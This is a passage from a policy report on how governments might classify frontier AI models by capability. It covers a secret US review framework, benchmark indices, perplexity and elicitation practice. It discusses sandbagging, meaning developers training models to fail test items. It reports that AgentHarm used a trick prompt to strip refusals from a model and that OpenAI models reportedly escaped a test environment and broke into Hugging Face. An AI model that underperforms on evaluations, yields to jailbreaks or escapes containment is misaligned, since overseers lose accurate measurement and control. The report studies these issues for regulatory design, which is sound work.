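- during the 30 days the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on access for the developer's own employees;
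- officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

The leaked definition, if accurate, doesn't match the order well. The order describes a threshold of cyber capability, whereas "state-of-the-art" compares a model with its rivals, as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities does. "National security risks" could also extend well beyond hacking. One person familiar with the framework told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

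Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That should make the test more accurate, since an early version may lack skills that later training adds, but it also leaves little time to act on the result. The government has at most 30 days before the first partners get a model, while attackers can spend years after its release working out what it can do.

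Excluding open models leaves a large gap, because nobody can recall published weights. A voluntary American scheme could reach American developers of open models but would hardly reach Chinese ones, and a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it was never the right tool for Chinese developers. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported in the same week that officials were considering extending the scheme to open models.

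Protect Democracy asked four federal offices on 7 August for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. By 1 September it had received no records, and it asked a federal court in Washington to order their release by the end of the month. It is not seeking the classified benchmark. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

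The NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wants access to "all" models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). At least one review has taken place. Altman called the voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process", according to AINauten's *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its own "critical" level for cyber capability, which makes it an obvious candidate for designation as a covered frontier model. Being reviewed does not give a model that designation, however, and neither OpenAI nor the government is known to have announced it for Astra.

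### Licensing by another name, or too weak?

Critics on the right and the left say the scheme is in effect a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cited the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation that the order had created an involuntary approval regime. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, spoke of a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only.

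Just Security argues that even if Section 3(c) didn't exist, the administration would have needed a statute to create mandatory licensing lawfully, and that courts would immediately block an attempt without one. But Section 3(c) limits only what Section 3 authorises, so it doesn't affect the export-control law used for the June directive to Anthropic. Developers will remember that directive when deciding whether to volunteer their next models. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also called Altman to warn him against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval, although OpenAI had agreed to delay the release.

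Other critics find the scheme too weak. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says that, judging by the leaks, the framework misses many core AI safety concerns. According to Axios' sources, the framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, although OpenAI models had escaped a test environment in July and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Brennan Center doubts that the agencies have the capacity to carry out the scheme, since CISA has lost a third of its staff. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful. It accepts that the order rules out an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI, but sees the government benchmark as the foundation that a workable mandatory regime would need.

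These complaints are compatible, because the scheme imposes hardly any duties but the government can still put heavy pressure on a company that stays out or releases a model too soon. The larger problem for a system meant to classify models by capability is that outsiders cannot connect this pressure to a test result. A licensing law would at least have to state what a developer must show to get a licence. The Great American AI Act draft would put some duties into statute but assign them mainly by revenue.

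### Should the test be secret?

People usually worry that developers will train their models on a public test. Suppose a test has 100 exercises and a threshold of 50, and a model can solve 40% of them without having seen the answers. If 20 exercises leak and the model memorises the answers, its expected score is 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 52, which is above the threshold even though the model lacks the capability.

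A developer that wants to avoid the label has the opposite incentive, and could train the model to fail the exercises it recognises. Larch solves 62 of 100 exercises with good elicitation. If it deliberately failed 20 leaked ones, its expected score would fall to 0.62 × 80, or about 50, which might be just low enough to stay below the threshold. Keeping the exercises secret makes this sandbagging harder, and keeping the threshold secret prevents the developer from knowing how far the score has to fall. Secrecy also has a security benefit, because realistic hacking exercises may contain flaws that exist in real software, and foreign intelligence services would learn something from a published threshold about what the United States can detect or defend against.

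Because the tests are secret, outsiders can't find mistakes in them. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, objects that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge the benchmarks and thresholds. If an NSA tester gave Larch a plain prompt and one attempt, the resulting score of 30 would look as official as a 62 from careful testing. If the test were public, a university laboratory could give Larch a command line, rerun the exercises and report the difference. Developers also can't plan around a threshold they don't know, whereas they can calculate their training compute months ahead. The order reduces these problems a little by letting agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

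The case for secrecy is strong for the test exercises, reasonable for the exact threshold and weak for the method. Attackers already know that it helps to give a model a command line and ten attempts, so publishing those details would teach them nothing, and it would let outside experts judge the quality of the elicitation. Examination boards similarly publish the syllabus and past papers but keep this year's questions secret. The case for keeping the framework secret is weaker still, because it consists of rules about access, confidentiality and partners. Keeping it private mostly helps the companies included in the preview. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left and right wants the framework published and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

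### Repairs that would keep the benchmark classified

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Liu proposes that the Department of Defense (the Department of War in the order) appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and limits on their outside work keep them from depending on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when authorising cloud services for government use.

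Such an assessor could rerun a classified test with better tools and tell the NSA that its score was too low, without publishing any of the exercises. Liu accepts that this extra step would take time and money. A more serious weakness is that the centres' defence contracts come from the department that the NSA belongs to, so the centres, though independent of OpenAI and Anthropic, would be less clearly independent of the NSA.

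The order has no published criteria for trusted partners. Liu also proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on the function an organisation performs. A water utility or a regional bank could then see whether it qualified for early access to a model that might find security flaws in its own network.

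## Can test scores be turned into a legal threshold?

Combining several test scores into one number and setting a threshold on it is technically easy, and three outside experts showed the European Commission how in 2025. Keeping the threshold meaningful is harder, because benchmarks become less useful over time, a broad score can miss a narrow danger, and someone still has to decide where to set the threshold. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a benchmark threshold. The AI Act as amended in July 2026 still has only the compute threshold, and the Commission had postponed its work on the systemic-risk criteria that February.

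### Building one score from several tests

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out the experts' method, which would put a number on the Act's comparison with "the most advanced" models. The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), published the paper, noting that it does not represent the Commission's position.

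The regulator first chooses benchmarks. Each should be widely accepted (with more than 100 citations, for instance), publicly available, and hard enough that the best models still have room to improve. It should measure general ability or add a skill that the others miss. As a rough guide, it should cost no more than $1,000 and three days of one person's time to run. The experts suggest six:

- MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question;
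- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour;
- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems;
- HumanEval, a set of programming exercises;
- 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding agents (models that work through a task on their own, using tools);
- a "lite" selection from MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning engineering.

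The regulator then runs the benchmarks on many models, strong and weak. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, reduces each model's scores to a single number. If each model is plotted as a point according to its scores, the points form a long, thin cloud, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along that direction is its score on the first principal component, which the experts interpret as general capability.

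For each benchmark, let *x* be the model's score, *m* the average score of all the models in the table, *s* the spread of those scores, and *c* the weight from the PCA. The combined score is the sum, over all the benchmarks, of

*c* × (*x* − *m*) ÷ *s*.

Subtracting *m* and dividing by *s* puts every benchmark on the same scale. Once the table is fixed, *m*, *s* and *c* are constants, so the formula simplifies to one multiplier per benchmark and one number to subtract. Using only the first four benchmarks and 33 models, Hobbhahn and colleagues get

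Score = 2.60 × *P* + 3.27 × *G* + 2.30 × *L* + 1.98 × *H* − 5.25,

where *P* is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, *G* on GPQA-diamond, *L* on MATH-level-5 and *H* on HumanEval, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier mainly because the models' scores on it were closest together. After allowing for spread, the four benchmarks count almost equally, with shares between 0.23 and 0.26.

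PCA ranks the models but doesn't determine where the upper tier should begin. The regulator sets that threshold by picking a reference model it considers borderline and using that model's score. The experts used OpenAI's GPT-4o and called the choice arbitrary.

### The worked example

GPT-4o's combined score is 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98, or 0.993 before the multipliers are rounded. These are nine of the 33 models:

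| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.107 |
| o1-preview | 0.813 | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.951 | 2.792 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.775 | 0.561 | 0.566 | 0.939 | 1.779 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.714 | 0.449 | 0.603 | 0.823 | 1.108 |
| GPT-4o (threshold) | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.993 |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.942 |
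| GPT-4o mini | 0.632 | 0.444 | 0.521 | 0.878 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.523 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.658 |

Nine of the 33 models reach the threshold, including GPT-4o itself. Only two would if the regulator had chosen o1-preview as the reference model. The experts leave that choice to the authority's legal, policy and risk judgment.

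The statistical method matters much less, since a plain average of the four scores picks out the same nine models. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a similar method and would recommend it to an authority that wanted the simplest reasonable one. A plain average seems the better choice for a law because a judge or a small company could check the result by hand.

DeepSeek-R1 was one of the strongest openly available models of its time, yet it came 31st of 33. It kept using up its token allowance before submitting an answer. The experts acknowledge that their elicitation of this model was broken and that the table is only a demonstration. Other rows look wrong too. Guessing on MMLU-Pro should score about 10%, but Llama 2 13B scored zero and QwQ-32B-Preview scored 2.7%, so both probably failed to give answers in a usable form. A regulator could at least automatically reject any score below chance.

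The experts also propose early cutoffs to save money. If a model scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, it is assumed not to have high-impact capabilities, and its provider can stop testing. The next cutoffs are 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5, though the wording leaves unclear whether missing one of them is enough to stop. Only the remaining models need the expensive agent tests. The percentages are illustrative, and none of the nine models above the threshold would have been ruled out early. But DeepSeek-R1's faulty MMLU-Pro score of 49.9% would have ruled it out at the first cutoff, with no further testing required.

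### How stable is the ranking?

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested their method by altering the data and checking how much the ranking changed. They measured the change with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. With 33 models there are 528 pairs, and a tau of 0.91 means about 23 of those pairs swapped order.

| Disturbance | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
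| Random noise of 2.5 percentage points on every score | 0.97 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 |
| Random noise of 10 points | 0.72 or 0.82 (the report prints both) |
| Removing one benchmark | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Removing two benchmarks | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Calculating the weights without 20 of the 33 models | 0.98 |
| Calculating the weights without 30 of the 33 models | 0.81 |

The experts conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though they call the analysis preliminary. That seems fair for ranking models in general, but a legal threshold depends on the few models close to it, and an overall measure of rank provides little information about those. Noise of 2.5 points on each benchmark typically moves the combined score by about 0.13. Mistral Large missed the threshold by 0.05 and Qwen2.5-72B cleared it by 0.12, so ordinary noise could have reversed either result.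 On GPQA-diamond alone, three or four more correct answers out of 198 would have put Mistral Large in the upper tier.

Random noise also affects strong and weak models alike, whereas poor elicitation can lower one model's score without affecting the others, as it did with DeepSeek-R1. The robustness tests don't cover this error. The proposal includes fixed instructions meant to prevent it. The model reasons step by step without seeing worked examples, and the tester averages three runs for three of the four question sets. Agents get a command line, a Python tool and an editing tool. The experts don't ask for the best possible set-up because they only need to compare models with one another. That is reasonable for a relative standard like the Act's, as long as the set-up lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

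### Replacing worn-out benchmarks

Both the benchmarks and the reference model are now out of date. In February 2025 the experts called GPQA-diamond clearly unsaturated, meaning that the best models were still well short of the maximum. By July they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. According to Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling*, all frontier models now score between 91% and 95% on GPQA-diamond, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has scored 94.6% on it and 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

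Under the old formula, a model with 94% on all four benchmarks would score 4.29, and one with 100% would score 4.90. That leaves 0.61 points for all further progress, less than the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The proposal would remove a benchmark once the three best models come within one percentage point of its maximum. That rule can fail if the benchmark contains errors. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, MMLU-Pro's predecessor, have errors, so a model that gives correct answers can't score much above 93%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, and companies then stopped reporting the figure. Under a strict one-point rule, MMLU would never have counted as saturated. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator set a lower maximum for benchmarks with errors, but someone would first have to find the faulty questions.

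They recommend updating the benchmarks, threshold, list of models and test instructions every six months. To replace a benchmark, the regulator has to run the new test on old models as well as new ones, and recalculate every average, spread and weight. Developers may have withdrawn some of the old models. The new scores are on a different scale, where 0.99 no longer has any particular meaning. Some older models also drop out of the tier as the best models improve and the threshold rises with them.

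A linked scale would avoid some of this work. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses item response theory to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A model can then be scored from whichever benchmarks it has been tested on, as the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes, so a regulator can add a harder test without rerunning everything. The scores are still uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4. The best models have been gaining about 16.6 points a year, so that range covers roughly five months of progress.

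### Leaked answers and deliberate failures

Benchmark contamination occurs when test questions and their answers end up in a model's training data. The JRC proposal makes this more likely, because providers can only test their own models if all the questions are public. Contamination causes false positives and also gives a provider an argument for leaving the tier, since a high score might only show that the model had memorised the answers.

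Hidden questions of the same kind would help settle that argument. If Larch, the hacking model, answered 80% of the public questions correctly and 55% of the hidden ones, its developer could fairly claim that memorization explained much of the difference. If the scores were reversed, the regulator should suspect that someone had trained the model to do badly on the public questions. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator could use hidden test sets to check for both problems.

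They also expect reputation to discourage deliberate underperformance, because companies advertise these same scores to customers. That would deter a provider from making its model look generally weak, but a provider whose model is just above the threshold would only need to lower its score slightly. Qwen2.5-72B would have fallen below the threshold with about seven fewer correct answers out of 198 on GPQA-diamond, a difference few customers would notice.

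If a regulator gets a substantially better result than the provider "with the same methods", the experts would let the regulator's result prevail. This guards against a provider that misreports its own test, but it would not have helped with Larch, because the second tester reached 62 by using a different method. To cover such cases, a law would also need to accept results obtained with better methods.

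### Why a broad score can miss a narrow danger

A general index measures what different tests have in common. In the worked example, the index keeps only the first principal component, which accounts for 69% of the variation between models, and drops the second (18%) and third (6%). If a model is unusually good at one thing and ordinary at everything else, the index leaves out much of that strength.

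Suppose a law sets a threshold of 0.64 on a plain average of test scores, about where GPT-4o stands, and Larch averages 0.55 on the four general benchmarks. That average doesn't include hacking, so it makes no difference whether the tester finds that Larch can solve 30 or 62 of the 100 hacking exercises. If the regulator adds those exercises as a fifth benchmark, Larch's average becomes (4 × 0.55 + 0.62) ÷ 5 = 0.564, which is still below the threshold. Larch would have to solve all 100 to reach 0.64.

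In a companion report, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), Vanschoren, one of the three experts, argues that classification should consider both general capability and tests for particular harms. A model well behind the best on general benchmarks may still help with cyberattacks, and a test of general reasoning may not reveal that a model can give dangerous biological instructions. The particular harms are the four that providers must always assess under the Code of Practice: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

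Because targeted tests are expensive, Vanschoren would test models in two stages. Every general-purpose model would first take cheap tests of general capability, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceeded the capability threshold, or were meant for sensitive uses such as medicine or critical infrastructure, would then take the targeted tests.

But this first stage could screen out models that the second is meant to catch. Larch would never reach the cyber test, because it is below the general threshold, its developer sells it as an ordinary assistant, and the quick checks don't cover hacking. Adding short hacking and biology tests to the first stage would fix this with modest extra work.

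Many existing safety benchmarks also measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do, which makes them a poor basis for a capability tier. AI Luminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how well a model resists prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers. A model trained to refuse would do well whatever its capabilities. Vanschoren describes safety benchmarks as a filter for harmful propensities, so they are better suited to a law about how models behave.

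A threshold for a single danger can be absolute. "Breaks into a defended company network without help" describes the same ability whatever other models can do, so a model would not leave the tier just because newer ones had overtaken it. The regulator would still have to revise the test as attackers' tools and network defences changed. The American executive order follows this approach for cyber capability, though with a secret threshold. In the EU, the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities leaves unclear whether a model must match the leaders in all skills or in just one dangerous skill. If one skill is enough, a hacking test could put Larch in the upper tier directly. Otherwise the Commission would have to use Annex XIII, which lets it consider benchmarks of any kind.

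### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and needs no exam questions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist argued for it as a common metric for AI developers and a basis for shared safety standards. The proposal concerns voluntary limits among companies, but a law could use the same metric.

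A model's loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well it predicts text, and a lower loss means better prediction. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If that was 0.4, the word contributes −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, and the loss is the average of these values over a long text. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

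On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the proposal, each company would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

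Perplexity may appeal to a regulator worried about weak elicitation because the tester doesn't have to choose a prompt, tools or a number of attempts. But it avoids these choices by measuring only the raw model that comes out of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. It leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for completing tasks such as writing working code.

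Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The figures strongly support the first objection. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90 but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A rule covering models with a loss below 0.89 would have caught GPT-4.5 and missed o3, which scores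 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a "lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A regulator that relied on loss would get the same kind of false negatives that a weak test produces.

Some evidence suggests that a limit on perplexity would still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall, which is 52% as fast (plausible range 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace. That would be more useful to companies trying to slow down together than to a law that has to classify individual models, because successive models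 could stay just within the limit and still become more dangerous.

Scores are also difficult to compare between companies. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, give different scores. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, the average losses per token are 0.90 and 1.125. Ivanov corrected for this and tested every model on the same new texts, so a regulator with access to the raw models could do the same.

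Gaming would be harder to prevent. Ivanov notes that a model which never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can be as capable as any other. A real developer would use a subtler method.

Kaplan's alternative, as Faisal describes it, combines a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the numbers. Faisal also reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some of its best, with less than 10²⁶ operations. If that figure counts everything the statutes count, those models fall below the compute thresholds in California, New York and South Korea.

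### What a legal threshold needs

A company has to be able to predict which tier its model will fall into, and it should not be able to change the tier by gaming the measure. The measure also has to track the danger the law addresses, and the regulator needs a way to keep the measure up to date.

| Measure | Predictable? | Hard to game? | Good sign of risk? | Easy to update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
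| JRC index | Yes, until the next six-monthly update | No, for models near the threshold | For broad ability only | Needs new weights and a new threshold each time |
| Linked scale, such as the Epoch index | Partly, as estimates carry wide ranges | Better, if the regulator picks the tests | For broad ability only | Yes, new tests join the same scale |
| Test for a single danger | Less so if the test is secret | Better, with secret exercises and outside testers | Yes, for that danger | Needs specialists to revise it |
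| Perplexity | Yes, developers can measure it during training | No, unless someone inspects the raw model | Weak, as it leaves out later training | Yes, with new text |

Predictability and resistance to gaming conflict, as they do with the classified American benchmark. Publishing the method and some sample questions, but not the scored ones, would give companies a good idea of how their models would score without letting them aim for an exact score.

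None of the four measures does well on every count, so a law would probably need two of them. A general index is cheap enough to run on every model and could create a presumption, as training compute does now. Unlike a compute threshold, it would also catch a model that became highly capable with little compute. Separate tests for hacking and biological weapons could then place a model in the upper tier whatever its general score. Each test would need its own threshold, because an average could hide a high score on one danger.

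Models close to a threshold need different treatment because their classification depends partly on luck. In the JRC example, a band of 0.26 on either side of GPT-4o's score, about twice the effect of 2.5-point noise, would have contained Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini and Amazon's Nova Pro. The regulator could retest those four more thoroughly before deciding. This band would still have missed DeepSeek-R1, whose score was far from the threshold, so the regulator would also have to investigate any score that seemed implausibly low for the model's size, training or reputation.

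The Commission could add benchmarks to the Act by delegated act. But updating them every six months would be hard for an institution that has kept the same compute threshold despite wide agreement that it is out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, finds that the capabilities involved in AI research are also getting harder to measure. The law could fix the procedure for choosing tests and thresholds, and leave the tests and numbers to an expert body that can replace them quickly.

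## What would a standard elicitation procedure require?

A standard elicitation procedure would specify which techniques testers should try, how long they should keep trying and what they should record. Each common technique has raised scores in at least one experiment, but the gains vary widely between models, and a technique that helped an older model may do little for a newer one.

### What each technique adds

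Rewording a request takes almost no effort. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to a set of school maths problems raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7%. Reasoning models already work step by step without being told. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which several models answered 198 hard science questions 25 times each, with and without such an instruction. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini gained only about three percentage points from it.

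A tester can also put worked examples in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM model on the same school problems, with eight solved problems before each new one. PaLM got 17.9% right when the examples gave only answers and 56.9% when they included the reasoning. But DeepSeek reported when it released its reasoning model R1 in 2025 that worked examples consistently made R1's results worse, and it advised users simply to describe the problem.

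Tools matter most for tasks that take many steps. A model needs agent software, often called a scaffold, to pass its commands to the tools and return the results. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 real software faults. The model fixed 2.7% when it received the relevant files and wrote each repair in one go, 11% with an ordinary command line, and 18% with commands designed for language models. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports solving 95% of a set of high-school hacking exercises by combining simple tools with better prompts and repeated attempts, compared with 29% and 72% in earlier work. Newer models explain part of that rise, but the techniques were simple enough for an attacker to copy.

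*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of further training and longer reasoning on one open model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The model first answered 8 of 30 problems correctly on a 2024 American mathematics competition. After 26 minutes of further training on 1,000 problems with written-out reasoning, it answered 15 correctly. Adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop then made it reason for longer and raised its score to 17. A thousand problems is very little to learn mathematics from, so the training probably brought out ability that the model mostly had already. Longer reasoning added only two correct answers, but in UK AISI's hacking tests of March 2026, a larger computing budget also kept raising the score.

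Removing refusals can have the largest effect. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2025) gave models harmful tasks to carry out with tools, such as committing fraud, and graded how much of each task they completed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.5% when asked directly. A standard trick prompt raised its score to 68.7%, because its refusal rate fell from 85% to about 17%. A test-only version without safety training avoids refusals more reliably, since no trick prompt works every time.

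UK AISI cites research estimating that elicitation improves a model's performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. Larch, the invented model from the hacking example, took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train. On that estimate, good elicitation could make it perform like a model trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations and tested without such elicitation. That whole range is well above the EU's compute threshold.

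A regulator can't correct a weak test by adding a standard allowance for each missing technique, because the gains from different techniques overlap. With more attempts, Larch would have solved some of the same exercises that it solves with a command line. The *Autonomy evals guide*, a collection of resources from the evaluation group METR, includes research that predicts a model's performance after further elicitation, but describes such estimates as very approximate. The tasks used for the estimates may have suited the best GPT-4 agents of the time too well, which would exaggerate the gains.

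### What fifty attempts can do

If a model has a probability *p* of succeeding at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A tester who made only one attempt would most likely record a failure.

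The formula gives wrong answers when the tester applies it to an average success rate. Suppose Larch solves 5% of 100 exercises on its first attempt. If it has a 5% chance at every exercise, 50 attempts at each will solve about 92 of them. If it always solves the same five and can never solve the others, 50 attempts will still solve five. Real models fall between these extremes. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), an open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of a set of software repairs with one attempt at each and 56% with up to 250. If every repair had had the same 15.9% chance, 50 attempts would have solved practically all of them. The tester therefore has to run the attempts, or at least estimate the chance of success separately for each exercise.

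Attempts are also not always independent. A model that misunderstands an exercise may make the same mistake all 50 times, so the later attempts add little information. On a live network, a failed attack may alert the defenders and make later attempts less likely to succeed.

Counting a test as passed if any of many attempts succeeds is realistic when failed attempts use little time and few resources, nobody notices them, and the attacker can tell which attempt worked. These conditions hold for an attacker looking for a flaw in a downloaded copy of a program, but not for someone growing a virus in a laboratory, where each attempt may take weeks and use up scarce materials. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post on good testing practice, recommends allowing many attempts where the threat makes them relevant, as in coding. Elsewhere it also accepts weaker methods, such as generating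 several answers and submitting the best-looking or most common one. The model or its software must then choose without being told which answer is right, as a real user would.

### What existing guidance asks of testers

The most detailed public procedure is a set of guidelines from METR (2024). It aims to find what a model could do after a moderate amount of improvement, without the tester having to carry out every improvement. The tester works through these steps:

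1. Give the model basic further training in following instructions and using tools. Provide at least a command line, room for step-by-step reasoning, and a way to manage tasks that exceed the length of text it can handle at once.
2. Run a set of practice tasks, read the records of what went wrong, and fix the most important causes.
3. Stop once no easily fixable faults remain and either every major type of failure has had attention, or the top five have and new types keep emerging.
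4. Run a separate set of test tasks. If an easily fixable fault spoils a run, repair it and run the task again, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success.
5. Check for signs that the test itself went wrong, write a report, and sign a declaration about its quality.

METR sorts a model's failures into three types, which determine how the tester may handle them. A failure is "spurious" if a small fix would remove it on almost any task. Examples are a refusal, a truncated instruction, or an answer the model submitted unchecked with plenty of budget left. Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept is a "real" failure. The tester should try to reduce real failures on the practice tasks but must not fix any that appear in the final test. A "tradeoff" failure comes from a habit that helps on some tasks and hurts on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the model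 runs out of budget. The tester may patch these failures or treat them as real, but only after making a reasonable attempt to fix them on the practice tasks.

Counting a spoiled run as a success gives the model credit for a task it never finished, and a provider facing heavier duties would surely object. For a legal test, it is much safer to repair the fault and run the task again. METR acknowledges that sorting failures wrongly can push the result in either direction. It also describes its guidelines as reasoned guesses, since it had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them. METR wrote them mainly for autonomous abilities, but a companion protocol suggests they could help with any evaluation that depends on capability (METR, 2024).

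UK AISI's protocol is a checklist for its own researchers. It covers how to design experiments, including a pilot study and a suitable baseline, and how to write prompts and build agents. The Frontier Model Forum's report describes what its member companies do or consider good practice. Only the EU's Code is directly connected to legal duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to elicitation that is at least "state-of-the-art" and minimises the risk of both under-elicitation and sandbagging. It lists computing budget, tools, agent software, prompts and further training as ways to achieve this, but doesn't require any particular combination.

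| | UK AISI | METR | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission (Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | Varies by technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources | Anyone who could retrain, prompt or modify the model | From low-skilled to well-resourced, depending on the threat | Those in the provider's own risk scenarios |
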